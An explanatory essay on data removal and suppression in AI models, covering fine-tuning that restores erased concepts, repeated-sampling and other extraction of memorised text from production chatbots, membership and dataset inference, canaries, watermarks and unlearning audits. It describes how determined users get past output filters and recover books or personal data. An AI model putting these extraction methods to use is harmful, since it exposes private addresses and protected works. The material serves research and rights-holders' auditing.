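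Most users don't have to do the training themselves, either. Users had downloaded the adapted models almost 15 million times, an average of more than 400 downloads per model, so one person's 15 minutes of training can serve hundreds of others.

Removing the songwriter's photographs from the training data protects her only slightly better against people like this than erasing her from the finished model. In one test of concept erasure, fine-tuning restored an erased object in less than seven minutes. Teaching a model a face from scratch takes about 15 minutes, though the comparison is loose because the hardware and targets differ.

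A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse to let users add a LoRA. It would also have to stop them from supplying her photographs as references, which Meta's Instagram feature allowed.

### Artists' styles

One experiment on styles removed far more than a single artist's work. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) used captions and image analysis to filter out art, then trained an image model on the remaining 9.1 million photographs. In a sample of 10,000 images, about 0.7% still showed some art, such as sculptures and logos, but none showed a painting. The researchers also chose a text encoder trained only on text, in case one trained on pictures already encoded what paintings look like.

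They then used LoRA to teach the model the styles of 17 artists from between 9 and 50 paintings each. In a user study, 76.2% of the time people preferred its imitations to those of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which received only the artist's name. The comparison was fairer when Stable Diffusion had the same kind of add-on, and the two models then did about equally well. Stable Diffusion's training data contained an estimated 191 million images with art, but this exposure made little difference once someone had supplied a couple of dozen paintings.

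Removing all art from the training data did more to hinder imitation when nobody trained the model further. Ren and colleagues also tried StyleAligned, a technique that copies the style of a reference picture without changing the model's parameters. On a measure of similarity to the artist's work, its images scored 0.47 with Stable Diffusion and only 0.22 with the model trained on photographs.

But no developer would remove all art on one painter's behalf. If Stability AI had deleted only Rutkowski's pictures, its model would still have learned from millions of other paintings. Users could probably still have imitated his style almost as well as before, with either a reference picture or a LoRA trained on 20 of the paintings he has posted online.

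Ren and colleagues conclude that restricting training data may not be enough to protect artists' styles. This fits the suggestion in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering works for precise knowledge, since a style is more like a general tendency than a fact.

Deleting Rutkowski's pictures would mainly have weakened the connection between his name and his style. Even for that, the developer would also have had to delete other people's imitations captioned with his name, which have presumably multiplied since users began typing it into prompts. For users who only typed his name, deletion would probably have achieved little more than the new text encoder in version 2.0 did.

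## How robust a constraint needs to be

A user who asks a chatbot for a song and doesn't get it may not be able to tell whether the developer removed the song from the training data or suppressed the output. The difference shows when a user disguises the request, repeats it thousands of times or trains the model further. Few users do any of these things, so before choosing a method, a developer should decide which users the constraint has to stop.

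### Two standards

The lower standard is suppression that holds in casual use, when people are not trying to defeat a safeguard. Someone who asks for the songwriter's chorus by its title, and asks again when the chatbot refuses, is still a casual user. A constraint meets this standard if such requests very rarely produce the chorus, regardless of what remains in the model's parameters.

Under the higher standard, the developer has to remove the data, and even someone determined to get the material must get no more help from the model than from one that never trained on it. The standard compares the two models because anyone who has the lyrics can teach them to an open-weight model, so no developer can promise that such a model will never produce them.

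Models can reproduce existing text even in casual use. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found that, depending on the model, an average of about 7% to more than 15% of the text chatbots wrote in answer to ordinary prompts also appeared word for word on the internet. Rates were similar in real conversations. Much of this overlap is presumably common phrases, but a few answers contained very long copied passages that nobody had tried to extract.

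### What decides between them

Five questions help a developer choose:

- Who would try to get the material, and why? A fan who wants lyrics will usually look elsewhere after a refusal. A stalker who wants an address may keep trying.
- Can people download the model? If so, the developer's filter doesn't cover their copies, and Bogen and colleagues point out that every business that builds on the model has to add its own.
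- How much harm does one failure do? One recited chorus costs the songwriter almost nothing, while one correct address can put someone in danger.
- Is the material easily available elsewhere? If it is, a determined person has little reason to attack the model, and a successful attack adds little harm.
- Can the developer correct a failure later? A company can quickly update a filter on its own servers, but it can't recall a downloaded model or make a reader forget an address.

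### How a rare output becomes likely

Suppose a model produces a certain output in 0.1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it appears at least once is

P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance per attempt and n is the number of attempts.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one appearance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

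The chance of getting the output at least once in 1,000 attempts is 63%, whether one person makes all the attempts or 1,000 people make one each. In the first case, that person will probably get the output, while in the second, each person has only a 0.1% chance. One copy per thousand requests hardly matters for lyrics, but for an address, it depends on who receives it.

To keep the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts below 1%, the developer would have to reduce p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, to about one in 100,000. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also block an account that keeps asking the same thing.

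Real probabilities vary enormously. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that one early Llama model had a 35.2% chance of completing a famous quotation about "careless people" when given the words before it. At that rate, seven attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, distinguish what a model has memorised from what someone could realistically get out of it. They compared how well Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, predicted *The Da Vinci Code* and a newer book by the same author that came out after the model's training data ended. By this test, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages that a user would almost certainly get word for word within 100,000 attempts.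 The least likely passages that counted as memorised had a probability of about 10^−21. At a thousand attempts a second, getting one of them would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

These figures assume that the user just samples repeatedly. Cooper and colleagues note that another way of choosing tokens can recover low-probability passages with about as much computation as 20 attempts. Anyone who has the model's parameters can choose whichever method works best, so a tiny probability protects the text less well in an open-weight model.

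Tests of unlearning often miss rare outputs because they check only the model's most likely answer. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2025) sampled many answers per question from unlearned models and found that leaks became much more likely as the number of answers grew. In one example, a model had to forget a news article about a Polish bus route whose number changed from 666 to 669. After unlearning with NPO, the model's most likely answer was nonsense, but at least one of 64 sampled answers contained the new number.

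The worst of 64 answers from a model retrained without the article did too, presumably because 669 is easy to guess. A leak after many attempts therefore doesn't prove that the model has retained the answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a method that repeatedly adds the model's worst leaks to the forget set. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the method left almost no leaks even with 128 answers per question.

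### Five cases

The table applies the deciding questions to five cases. It assumes that the developer runs the model on its own servers in every case except the celebrity's face.

| Case | Who would try hardest | Harm from one failure | Available elsewhere | Correctable later | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous lyrics | Fans and a few testers | Very small | Yes | Yes | Casual use |
| Private person's home address | Stalkers, abusive former partners | Severe | Sometimes, with effort | Only for future requests | Determined user |
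| Celebrity's face, open-weight image model | Makers of sexual deepfakes | Severe | Photographs are, new fakes are not | No | Determined user, but out of reach |
| Living artist's style | People who want cheap imitations | Small, but it adds up | Partly | Yes | Casual use |
| Accusation the model invented | Nobody in particular | Possibly severe | No | Only for future requests | Casual use, with very few failures |

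#### Famous lyrics in a closed chatbot

Anyone can find famous lyrics with a search engine, so a determined user gains almost nothing by getting them from a chatbot. A songwriter is harmed mainly if the chatbot recites her lyrics so readily that fans stop visiting licensed sites. If a million people a month ask for her lyrics and the safeguards fail 0.1% of the time, the chatbot gives out about 1,000 copies a month, which is probably tolerable. If they fail half the time, it gives out about 500,000 and is in effect a free lyrics service.

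Determined users can get past the safeguards in deployed systems. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering nearly whole copyrighted books from one production model, though most trials recovered 10% or less of the book. For published songs, this is a reason to keep testing the filter, but it doesn't by itself justify retraining the model. An unreleased album would need more protection, because the chatbot might be the only place to get it.

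#### A private person's home address

One correct answer to the wrong person can cause serious harm that the developer can't undo. That risk is the clearest reason for removal that a determined person can't get around.

ChatGPT has already given a journalist their own address and phone number, both out of date, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026). Tech Times' *AI Chatbots Can Leak Your Personal Contact Including Phone Numbers, Sensitive Data* (2026) traces what appear to be the same details to an old government document and reports that Claude, Grok and Perplexity declined similar requests.

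Gizmodo also recalls that phone books once listed nearly everyone in a city, and nobody thought this strange. But a stalker needed to know which city's book to open, and people could move away without leaving a searchable trail. According to Tech Times, privacy advocates worry that chatbots make forgotten information much easier to find.

Some of the data may come from data brokers. A1.ro's *ChatGPT poate să îți dezvăluie adresa și numărul de telefon* reports that 31 of California's 578 registered data brokers said they had shared consumer data with generative AI developers or sold it to them in the past year. It also quotes DeleteMe, a company that helps people remove their details from the internet, as saying that customer questions about generative AI rose 400% in seven months. DeleteMe has a commercial interest in such worries, and the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots give out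 correct addresses.

Users who looked for the source of a leaked phone number often found it on a single website, such as an employer's. An address that appears on only one or two pages is relatively easy to remove before training. An address is also easier to protect than a song in one respect, because a stalker has to recognise the right answer. If a model gives the true address once in 1,000 attempts and a different wrong address in each of the other 999, the stalker can't tell which is real. But the stalker can identify it if they already know the street or if one address comes up more often than the rest.

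Even after removal, the developer needs to filter web search results, which may contain the address. *K-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. It raises the problem that unlearning may keep personal data out of an agent's answers but leave traces in its written reasoning, its search queries or the instructions it sends to other programs. The developer has to check all of these.

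#### A celebrity's face in an open-weight image model

Every deciding question except availability clearly points to the higher standard here. Many people want to make sexual images of celebrities, one such image can do lasting harm, and the developer can't correct copies of the model that people have downloaded. Photographs of celebrities are easy to find, but this increases the risk because people can use them to make new fakes.

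Yet the developer can't meet the need behind this standard. Removal would satisfy the definition, but people could still use those photographs to teach the model her face.

Concept erasure is still worth doing because it stops some people who only type her name. But the developer's most important decision is whether to release the parameters. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can still add filters and update them when they fail.

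#### A living artist's style

Rutkowski was complaining largely about casual use, since his name had become a popular prompt. One more imitation by a determined user would have made little difference to him. If typing his name no longer produces his style, most of the imitations should stop.

The higher standard is also hard to define for a style. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on translations of historical Dutch literature and had another language model judge how closely the outputs resembled the originals. The models' writing resembled these works to some extent even before the training, and the training increased the resemblance. Unlearning with NPO then reduced it substantially but left detectable traces.

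A developer can't aim for zero resemblance, because some was there before training. It could aim for that original level, but if a model has already learned from an artist's work, nobody can know what the level was without retraining. The experiment covered text, and a painter's style may behave differently, but any model that can paint fantasy landscapes will presumably produce some that look a little like Rutkowski's.

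An artist who loses commissions because a client uses a private model to copy her style needs more protection than this. The client is determined and has a commercial motive, and changing the original model won't stop someone who can adapt it.

#### A false accusation that the model invented

If no training document accused Holmen of murder, the forget set is empty, and the original model already meets the standard for perfect removal. Retraining without the forget set would produce a model with the same chance of inventing the accusation.

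The developer could put other documents in the forget set, but it would be hard to know which ones. The false story about the Australian mayor Brian Hood may have come from accurate reports on the bribery he exposed. Deleting those reports would remove the truth along with whatever led to the error. For later models, the false claim itself may be in the training data, because news stories repeat the accusation against Holmen in order to deny it.

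Suppression is therefore the only kind of constraint that addresses the complaint. It needs to hold mainly in casual use, because an employer or neighbour who just types Holmen's name may believe a chatbot that calls him a murderer, while a user who tricked it into saying so knows where the claim came from.

Perhaps few people will ask about a man who isn't famous, but each probably has a reason. If 500 people ask about him over several years and the chatbot repeats the accusation 0.1% of the time, there is a 39% chance that at least one will see it. In this case, a constraint meant for casual use must be highly reliable, even though it needs little resistance to attack.

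The developer also has to prevent more than one specific false claim, because the model could invent a different crime next time. A chatbot would avoid inventing crimes if it said it had no reliable information about a private person, or if it answered only from sources it could cite and read them correctly.

### Whether casual use is enough

The lower standard has much in its favour. Ordinary use causes most of the harm in three of the five cases, and it is fair to hold developers responsible for that harm because they can test ordinary requests and fix what fails. They can't anticipate every trick, and a person who deliberately defeats a safeguard bears much of the responsibility for the result. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that some people might call their experiments atypical use. Recovering a whole book often cost them more than $100, and they repeat an earlier paper's remark that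 there are easier ways to pirate one. Bogen and colleagues want policymakers to judge developers by whether they took reasonable steps.

The line between casual and determined use isn't always clear. Two of the four production systems in the book study continued some of the books when the researchers asked them directly.

More basically, suppression leaves the complainant dependent on a safeguard the developer can drop. If the model still holds the songwriter's lyrics, they can reappear when the company relaxes its filter, offers the model through another product or publishes the parameters. OpenAI's filter on Hood's name, for instance, never covered its API. The songwriter can't see these decisions and may learn of one only when the chatbot recites her songs again. A warning doesn't guarantee a repair either. Ahmed and colleagues gave the companies 90 days' notice before publishing, but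 their method still worked on some of the systems after that period.

Removal reduces this dependence but doesn't end it. The developer may train its next model on a fresh copy of the web that includes her lyrics, and she would have no easy way to check. But removal keeps the existing model free of her lyrics even if the developer loses interest, which matters most if the developer might later release that model's parameters.

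For a closed model, an enforceable promise can provide some of the same security at much lower cost. A developer could make the songwriter a promise like the one in Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers. It could also agree to review that promise before releasing the weights of any model trained on her songs, because it could not enforce the filter after that.

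## Testing whether a work or a person's data was used in training

A promise that covers every model trained on the songwriter's work is useful to her only if she can find out which models those are. She also needs evidence of training if she objects to a company using her songs without permission. If she wants them removed from a model, someone first has to establish that it was trained on them. A complainant who just wants a chatbot to stop reciting lyrics needs only a record of the output.

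The available methods prove different things. A songwriter who tests a single song can at best show that the developer trained on it. Testing her whole catalogue can show that the developer used some of it, but not which songs. If she gets a model to reproduce a verse, she has good evidence that the words were in the training data in some form, but she can't tell which website they came from. She would need to see the data or reliable records of it to establish all of this.

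### Membership inference

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) defined the basic task in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. The tester has a record and access to a model's predictions, and must determine whether the record was in the training data. Researchers call this an attack because they first studied it as a threat to privacy. One of the paper's datasets came from hospital discharges, where simply being in the data can be sensitive.

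For language models, most tests start from the loss, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. Training on a song lowers the model's loss on it. But a low loss proves little by itself, because any model will find a chorus made of stock phrases predictable. The tester therefore compares two explanations for the loss:

Λ = p(loss | model trained on the song) / p(loss | model not trained on the song)

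This is a likelihood ratio. If Λ is 5, the observed loss is five times as likely from a model that trained on the song as from one that didn't. The tester picks a threshold τ and declares the song a member of the training data when Λ is above it. Two rates describe how well this works:

true-positive rate = Pr(Λ > τ | trained on the song)

false-positive rate = Pr(Λ > τ | not trained on the song)

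A higher threshold reduces false accusations but also misses more songs that the developer did use.

How much a positive result is worth depends on how likely training was to begin with:

odds after the test = odds before the test × true-positive rate / false-positive rate

If a test has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a positive result multiplies the odds that the developer used the song by five. If the songwriter started with a 50% chance that the developer had used her song, the odds go from 1:1 to 5:1, which is a probability of 83%. If she started at 10%, they go from 1:9 to 5:9, which is 36%. A negative result would barely change her estimate, lowering a 50% probability to 49%, because the test misses 95% of the songs that the developer used.

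A hit song appears on so many websites that a large web crawl probably includes it, and a test would add little. A songwriter with a complaint would learn most from testing an obscure song, but that song is less likely to be in the crawl, which makes a positive result more likely to be a false alarm.

### Near-chance results and flawed benchmarks

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data. They measured success mainly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. No test scored above 0.6 except on computer code.

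The paper gives two main reasons. Developers use enormous datasets and train on most texts only about once, so a single text leaves little trace. Texts in the training set also overlap with texts outside it. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training set also appeared in it, so the model had in effect been trained on parts of those articles.

Earlier papers that reported scores above 0.7 had taken their non-members from texts published after the model's training data ended. This guarantees that the model never saw them, but it also makes them newer than the members. Duan and colleagues made a similar comparison between Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 (members) and articles created from August 2023 onwards (non-members). The best score for the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796, because the test was partly detecting the age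 of the articles. They couldn't reproduce the earlier papers' exact conditions, so they don't claim that this explains the whole difference between their scores and the earlier ones.

The same problem affects a method for testing chatbots that reveal only their answers. *Many-Shot Regurgitation (MSR) Prompting* (Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2024) splits a text into segments and presents them as a conversation in which the model appears to have written every second segment, so that it will write the last one. Three models, including GPT-4, reproduced more exact wording from old Wikipedia articles than from recent ones. The models may have trained on the old articles, but they could also have learned the wording from other websites, which have had longer to quote those articles.

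Small differences between copies cause further errors. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token of a training text with a random one, the test based on loss alone never classified the altered text as training data. An ordinary typing error disrupts a text less than a random token does, but lyrics sites contain many errors, and the songwriter's own lyric sheet may not match the copy the developer used. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that the attacks they studied made the opposite error, often flagging items that merely resembled a training item. They point out that a developer accused in court could demonstrate these mistakes to the judge or jury.

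### Stronger tests with reference models

The tests with near-chance results were mostly cheap ones, which left open whether a more expensive test would succeed. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known attacks, LiRA, on a much larger scale than anyone had before:

1. They took a large collection of web text and trained many reference models, each on a random half of it.
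2. Any given text was therefore in the training data of about half the models.
3. They measured each model's loss on the text, which gave one range of values for models that had trained on it and another for models that hadn't.
4. They checked which range better fitted the loss of the model under test.

This attack estimates both halves of the likelihood ratio directly. The researchers trained over 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters and used 128 of them for each attack. Under normal training conditions, the AUC still stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the billion-parameter model. It reached 0.797 when the researchers trained a smaller model on the same data for ten passes.

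In one test, Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to have been in the training data, and 713 of them had been. Guessing would have found about 500, but a complainant who relied on the ranking would still have made 287 false accusations. The result for a single text could also flip when the researchers changed only the order of the training data.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from that year, using an experiment with a nearly ideal comparison. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released the training data and the order in which it was used. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the last stage of pretraining, and ran that stage again.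 They compared the result with the institute's own model, which had trained on the same data except for the insertions.

Training on a document a single time usually made it more predictable to the model. In 85.4% of the main pairs, the inserted document gained more predictability than its partner. But the gain varied so much between documents that it was rarely enough to identify a particular inserted document. The table shows how many inserted documents each method detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

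| Method | True-positive rate |
|---|---|
| No reference model | 1.6% at most |
| Reference model trained on the institute's data in another order | 3.7% |
| Twin as the reference model | 3.8% |
| Twin, with a correction for noise within each document | 8.8% |
| Twin, with the correction and a separate threshold for each type of document | 31.4% |

The test works better on some kinds of text than on others. With a separate threshold, it detected 52% of short posts from a question-and-answer site even without the correction for noise, compared with 5.5% of scientific papers. Lyrics are also short and often formulaic, so they may be among the easier cases, although nobody outside the company would have a twin of a commercial model.

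Repetition also makes a work easier to detect. For scientific papers, the true-positive rate rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight, though these figures are rough because only about 100 pairs support each of the higher ones. A popular song may be on hundreds of pages, so a test might well detect it. Later fine-tuning didn't hide the evidence, as 89% of the average effect remained after the researchers put both models through the institute's full process.

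### Can such a test count as proof?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no test of this kind can convince a third party, however good it becomes. A complainant has to show that the test has a low false-positive rate, meaning that a model trained without her song would be unlikely to produce the same result. To estimate that rate, she would have to train such models. But she doesn't know what else was in the training data or exactly how the developer trained the model, and she couldn't afford the training if she did. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) also describes comparable training data as difficult to construct.

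Testing the model on other songs it can't have been trained on wouldn't give her the false positive rate for her own song. If those songs are newer, the difference in dates is a problem again. Even if they were perfectly comparable, she would be measuring how one model behaves on many songs, when she needs to know how many models would give a false positive on hers. Suppose that, because of chance events in training, her song has a 50% probability of being unusually predictable to any model that wasn't trained on it, while all other songs outside the training data look normal. A check on 1,000 of those other songs would find no false positives, even though the rate for her song is 50%.

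Another reply is to compare texts published just before and just after the training data ends, so that their ages barely differ. This covers only a narrow range of works. It also fails if the developer collected a website long before the official cutoff date, because the site's texts from just before the cutoff would then not be in the training data.

A better reply is that someone who knows the training recipe and the data can estimate how a model would behave without the document. The experiment on OLMo 2 supports this, because a reference model trained on the same data in a different order did almost as well as the twin. Zhang and colleagues accept that this works when researchers control the training. But anyone who has the data can search it for the song, so a complainant with that access has little need for the estimate.

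A test result can be useful evidence without being proof. A songwriter choosing which of ten companies to contact could start with the ones whose models score highest, which seems reasonable. But she doesn't know the test's false-positive rate, so she can't tell how strong her evidence is. If the test detects 5% of the works that were used in training, a positive result makes the odds that her song was used five times higher when the false-positive rate is 1%, but leaves them unchanged when it is 5%. So for closed models, the objection to treating a positive result on one existing work as proof holds.

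### Dataset inference for a whole catalogue

A small effect that is invisible in one document can be obvious in the average of many. Dataset inference uses this to test a collection:

1. The owner gathers works that the developer may have used.
2. She gathers comparable works that the developer can't have had, such as unpublished drafts.
3. She calculates a membership score for every work.
4. A statistical test checks whether the published works score higher on average.

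In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that membership inference works on large language models only when the tester combines evidence from multiple documents. Their method adds up scores from individual paragraphs to judge whole documents and collections.

Banaei and colleagues calculated how many pairs of documents such a test needs. If d is the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences, then for a false-positive rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting real use, the number of pairs is roughly

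n ≈ (2.49 / d)²

With the twin as the reference model, d was 0.71 and 13 pairs were enough. An outsider could more realistically use an earlier version of the model, saved before the final stage of training. With that version, d fell to 0.27 and the test needed 87 pairs.

The songwriter has only 40 songs, so she would need a good reference model. She would also need matching songs that nobody has published. Her unreleased demos may not be suitable, because if they are less polished than her finished songs, a model could predict them less accurately for that reason alone.

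In the experiment, training on some scientific papers also made other scientific papers more predictable, and this side effect was larger than the effect of training on a given paper. A poorly matched comparison could therefore be very misleading. When the researchers compared 13 papers that neither model had been trained on with posts from the question-and-answer site, the test wrongly indicated more than 99.9% of the time that the developer had used the papers. Adding more papers would not have fixed this, because all of them shared the same bias.

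Publication also creates a bias. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles use the published name. Similarly, people quote and discuss the songwriter's released songs but not her demos. Dataset inference is therefore most convincing for works that few people have quoted.

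CDI (Copyrighted Data Identification) applies dataset inference to image models such as Stable Diffusion. It combines several weak signals from each picture and compares an owner's published pictures with similar ones that the developer can't have had. This is easier for photographers than for songwriters, because photographers often have dozens of unpublished frames from the same session. But they tend to publish the best ones, so they would have to choose the comparison pictures carefully. Rutkowski would find it harder to produce a set of finished paintings that he has never shown anyone.

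### Copyright traps and watermarks

The songwriter can avoid most of these problems if she prepares before the developer collects its data. Zhang and colleagues describe a test based on a canary, a meaningless string that she plants on her website. An earlier proposal for language models called such planted text a copyright trap. With the ranking that Zhang and colleagues add, it works as follows:

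1. She generates 1,000 random strings and picks one of them at random.
2. She hides that string in the code of her lyrics page, where crawlers will read it but visitors won't, and keeps the other 999 private.
3. When a new model comes out, she measures its loss on all 1,000 strings.
4. If the planted string is among the ten with the lowest loss, she concludes that the developer trained on her page.

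A model that never trained on the page has no reason to favour the planted string over the others. The chance that it lands in the top ten by luck is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In general, if X is the set of strings and the test accepts the top k,

false-positive rate ≤ k / |X|

She doesn't need a reference model or any knowledge of the other training data. The random choice guarantees the bound as long as the string doesn't influence anything else people publish, so the string should be meaningless and hidden.

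The test can have a low false-positive rate and still miss training that happened. One copy of the hidden string probably leaves too faint a trace, so she would want to repeat it across many pages, but a developer that cleans web pages or removes duplicates may delete the copies. She also needs the model's loss, which many companies don't reveal. Sonkar and Baraniuk note that OpenAI had stopped providing the probabilities needed to calculate it for its chat models. Like a robots.txt file, the string covers only her own site, so the test can't detect training on a fan page that copied her lyrics without the string.

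A watermark spreads the signal throughout the text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and software that writes or rewrites the text slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will also use green words slightly more often than expected. The owner, who knows the key, can count the green words in the model's output and calculate how likely the excess is to occur by chance. According to research that Zhang and colleagues cite, this can work when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark.

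One songwriter could not supply nearly that much, and few songwriters would let software choose their words. Watermarks are better suited to a company that wants to know whether a rival has fine-tuned a model on answers from the company's chatbot, since those answers could easily make up 5% of a small dataset.

### Extraction as proof

For works that are already online, the most persuasive evidence an outsider can get is usually the model's own output. If a chatbot writes out a long, distinctive passage, it almost certainly learned the passage from somewhere. Zhang and colleagues express this as an approximate bound:

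false-positive rate ≲ |P| / |U|

P is the set of prompts the tester tries, and U is the set of passages that could plausibly follow them. The bound assumes that a model that wasn't trained on the passage would be about equally likely to produce any passage in U. If a verse is 20 tokens long and each token has four plausible options, there are about 10^12 possible verses. If the songwriter tries 1,000 prompts, the chance that a model that wasn't trained on the verse will produce it is about one in a billion.

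The formula also shows how an extraction test can go wrong. A prompt that contains most of the verse leaves few plausible continuations, as does a chorus that repeats one line, so a match in either case is weak evidence that the model trained on the lyrics. The tester also has to switch off web search, or the chatbot may copy the lyrics from a page it has just opened. A summary isn't enough evidence either. Authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but Zhang and colleagues observe that a model could learn to do this from Wikipedia and reviews.

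A successful extraction shows that the words reached the model, but not that the developer copied a particular document. Liu and colleagues found that a model can reproduce a text after training only on near-copies and fragments of it. This distinction hardly matters if the songwriter objects to any use of her lyrics, but it matters a great deal if the dispute is about whether the developer crawled her own website after she opted out.

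Failure to extract a text is even weaker evidence that the text wasn't used in training. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training examples that LiRA had correctly identified. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. So a developer could have trained a model on a song that the model will almost never reproduce.

Safeguards make this problem worse for complainants. If a company responds to the songwriter's first complaint by adding a good lyrics filter, the chatbot stops reciting her songs, and she loses her easiest way to show that the company trained on them. She should therefore save the prompts, the full answers, the date and the model version before she complains.

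### Inspecting the training data

Searching the training data directly avoids the need for statistics. Anyone can do this for OLMo 2, because its training data is public. Banaei and colleagues wanted to make sure that their test documents were new to the model, so they searched all 8.3 tebibytes of the data for shared passages of at least 40 words and found 156 candidates that they had to replace. A songwriter could search for her lyrics in the same way, and artists have been able to search for their pictures in the public dataset behind Stable Diffusion.

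Searchers still have to decide what counts as a match. Liu and colleagues report that when OpenAI checked GPT-4's training data for test questions, it looked for shared strings of 50 characters, while Meta looked for eight shared tokens when it checked Llama 3's. A search for 40 shared words would miss a page that quotes only a two-line chorus. So if a developer tells the songwriter that it found no copies of her song, she should ask what it counted as a match. She should also ask which data it searched, because a developer may filter its collection before training and add other material during fine-tuning.

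Most commercial developers don't release their data. She can learn from a published summary of sources that a developer crawled a certain lyrics site, but usually not whether a given song survived the filtering. In a lawsuit, she could seek access through discovery, the process in which each side obtains relevant records from the other. An expert who can search the full dataset under a confidentiality order could settle within days a question that outside tests can't. But this is expensive and comes only after she has sued, so she needs weaker evidence first. An independent auditor could run the same search without a lawsuit if the developer agreed.

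### Which method suits which complainant

Someone with one short work, such as a song, should first try to extract it from the model if it is widely known, since models reproduce well-known works more readily. If that fails, a statistical test on a single song is unlikely to help, and the only good option is to search the training data. Before releasing their next work, they can plant a trap in it.

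A record company, newspaper or other owner of a large catalogue has more options. It probably has enough works for dataset inference, and it may have unpublished material to compare them with. It can plant traps across thousands of pages, and it can afford a lawsuit that would open the training data to inspection. It can also try extraction on many works and present only the successes, provided it reports how many prompts it tried.

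For a private person, the statistical tests are close to useless, since her data may appear in only one or two documents and she can't plant traps on other people's websites. Extraction can work for a fact like Susan's phone number because the digits follow no pattern. A chatbot without web access, given only the area code, would have about a one in ten million chance of guessing the number on its first attempt, and about a one in 10,000 chance within 1,000 different guesses. An image model that draws a recognisable face offers weaker evidence, because the image doesn't show which photographs the developer used.

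In most other cases, a private person has to rely on the developer, or on a regulator with access to the data, to run the search. She would have to give them her number or reference photographs so they know what to look for.

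## Testing whether data has been removed

Suppose a company tells the songwriter that it has removed her lyrics from its chatbot. If the chatbot then recites a verse without searching the web, the model still contains the words in some form. But failed attempts to elicit the lyrics, however many, can't show that they are gone, because a tester can try only a few of the possible prompts.

### The comparison with a retrained model

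The ideal test compares the altered model with one retrained without her songs. Because training involves chance, retrained models differ from each other, and the tester needs several to measure how much. But a developer with even one retrained model could release that instead of the altered model.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, apply the comparison to small models. Their audit estimates ε, the number in the definition of approximate removal that limits how far unlearned and retrained models may differ:

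1. The auditor takes a pool of data and picks half of it at random.
2. They train a model on that half and some other data, then run the unlearning method on that half.
3. They examine the result and guess which parts of the pool the model had trained on, skipping those they are unsure about.
4. They repeat this many times and count the correct guesses.

If the method removes data perfectly, about half the guesses will be right. The further the auditor's accuracy rises above half, the higher ε must be. In tests on images and Shakespeare's text, the lower bounds on ε were very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee, but often above 50 for methods without one, including gradient ascent. At ε = 50, the definition allows an outcome to be 5 × 10^21 times more likely under one procedure than the other, so it offers no practical guarantee.

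A high bound refutes a claim that data has been removed, but a low bound doesn't prove the claim, because a better auditor might guess more accurately. The audit also tests a method rather than a particular finished model, and it needs so many training runs that it would be too expensive to use on a large commercial chatbot.

### The six criteria in MUSE

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, made the comparison affordable by adding the material during fine-tuning. They took models with 7 billion parameters that had not seen certain news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They fine-tuned one copy on everything and another on everything except the forget set, which gave them a reference model. They then judged eight unlearning methods by six criteria:

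1. The model doesn't reproduce the forgotten text.
2. It can't answer questions about that text.
3. It doesn't reveal that it trained on the text.
4. It still works on other material.
5. It copes with large requests.
6. It copes with one request after another.

The table gives some of the results for news articles. The text and question columns show overlap with the correct words, on a scale from 0 to 100.

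| Model | Forgotten text | Questions about it | Membership score | Questions about other articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Reference model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2% | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 24.4% | 0 |
| NPO plus ordinary training on other articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |

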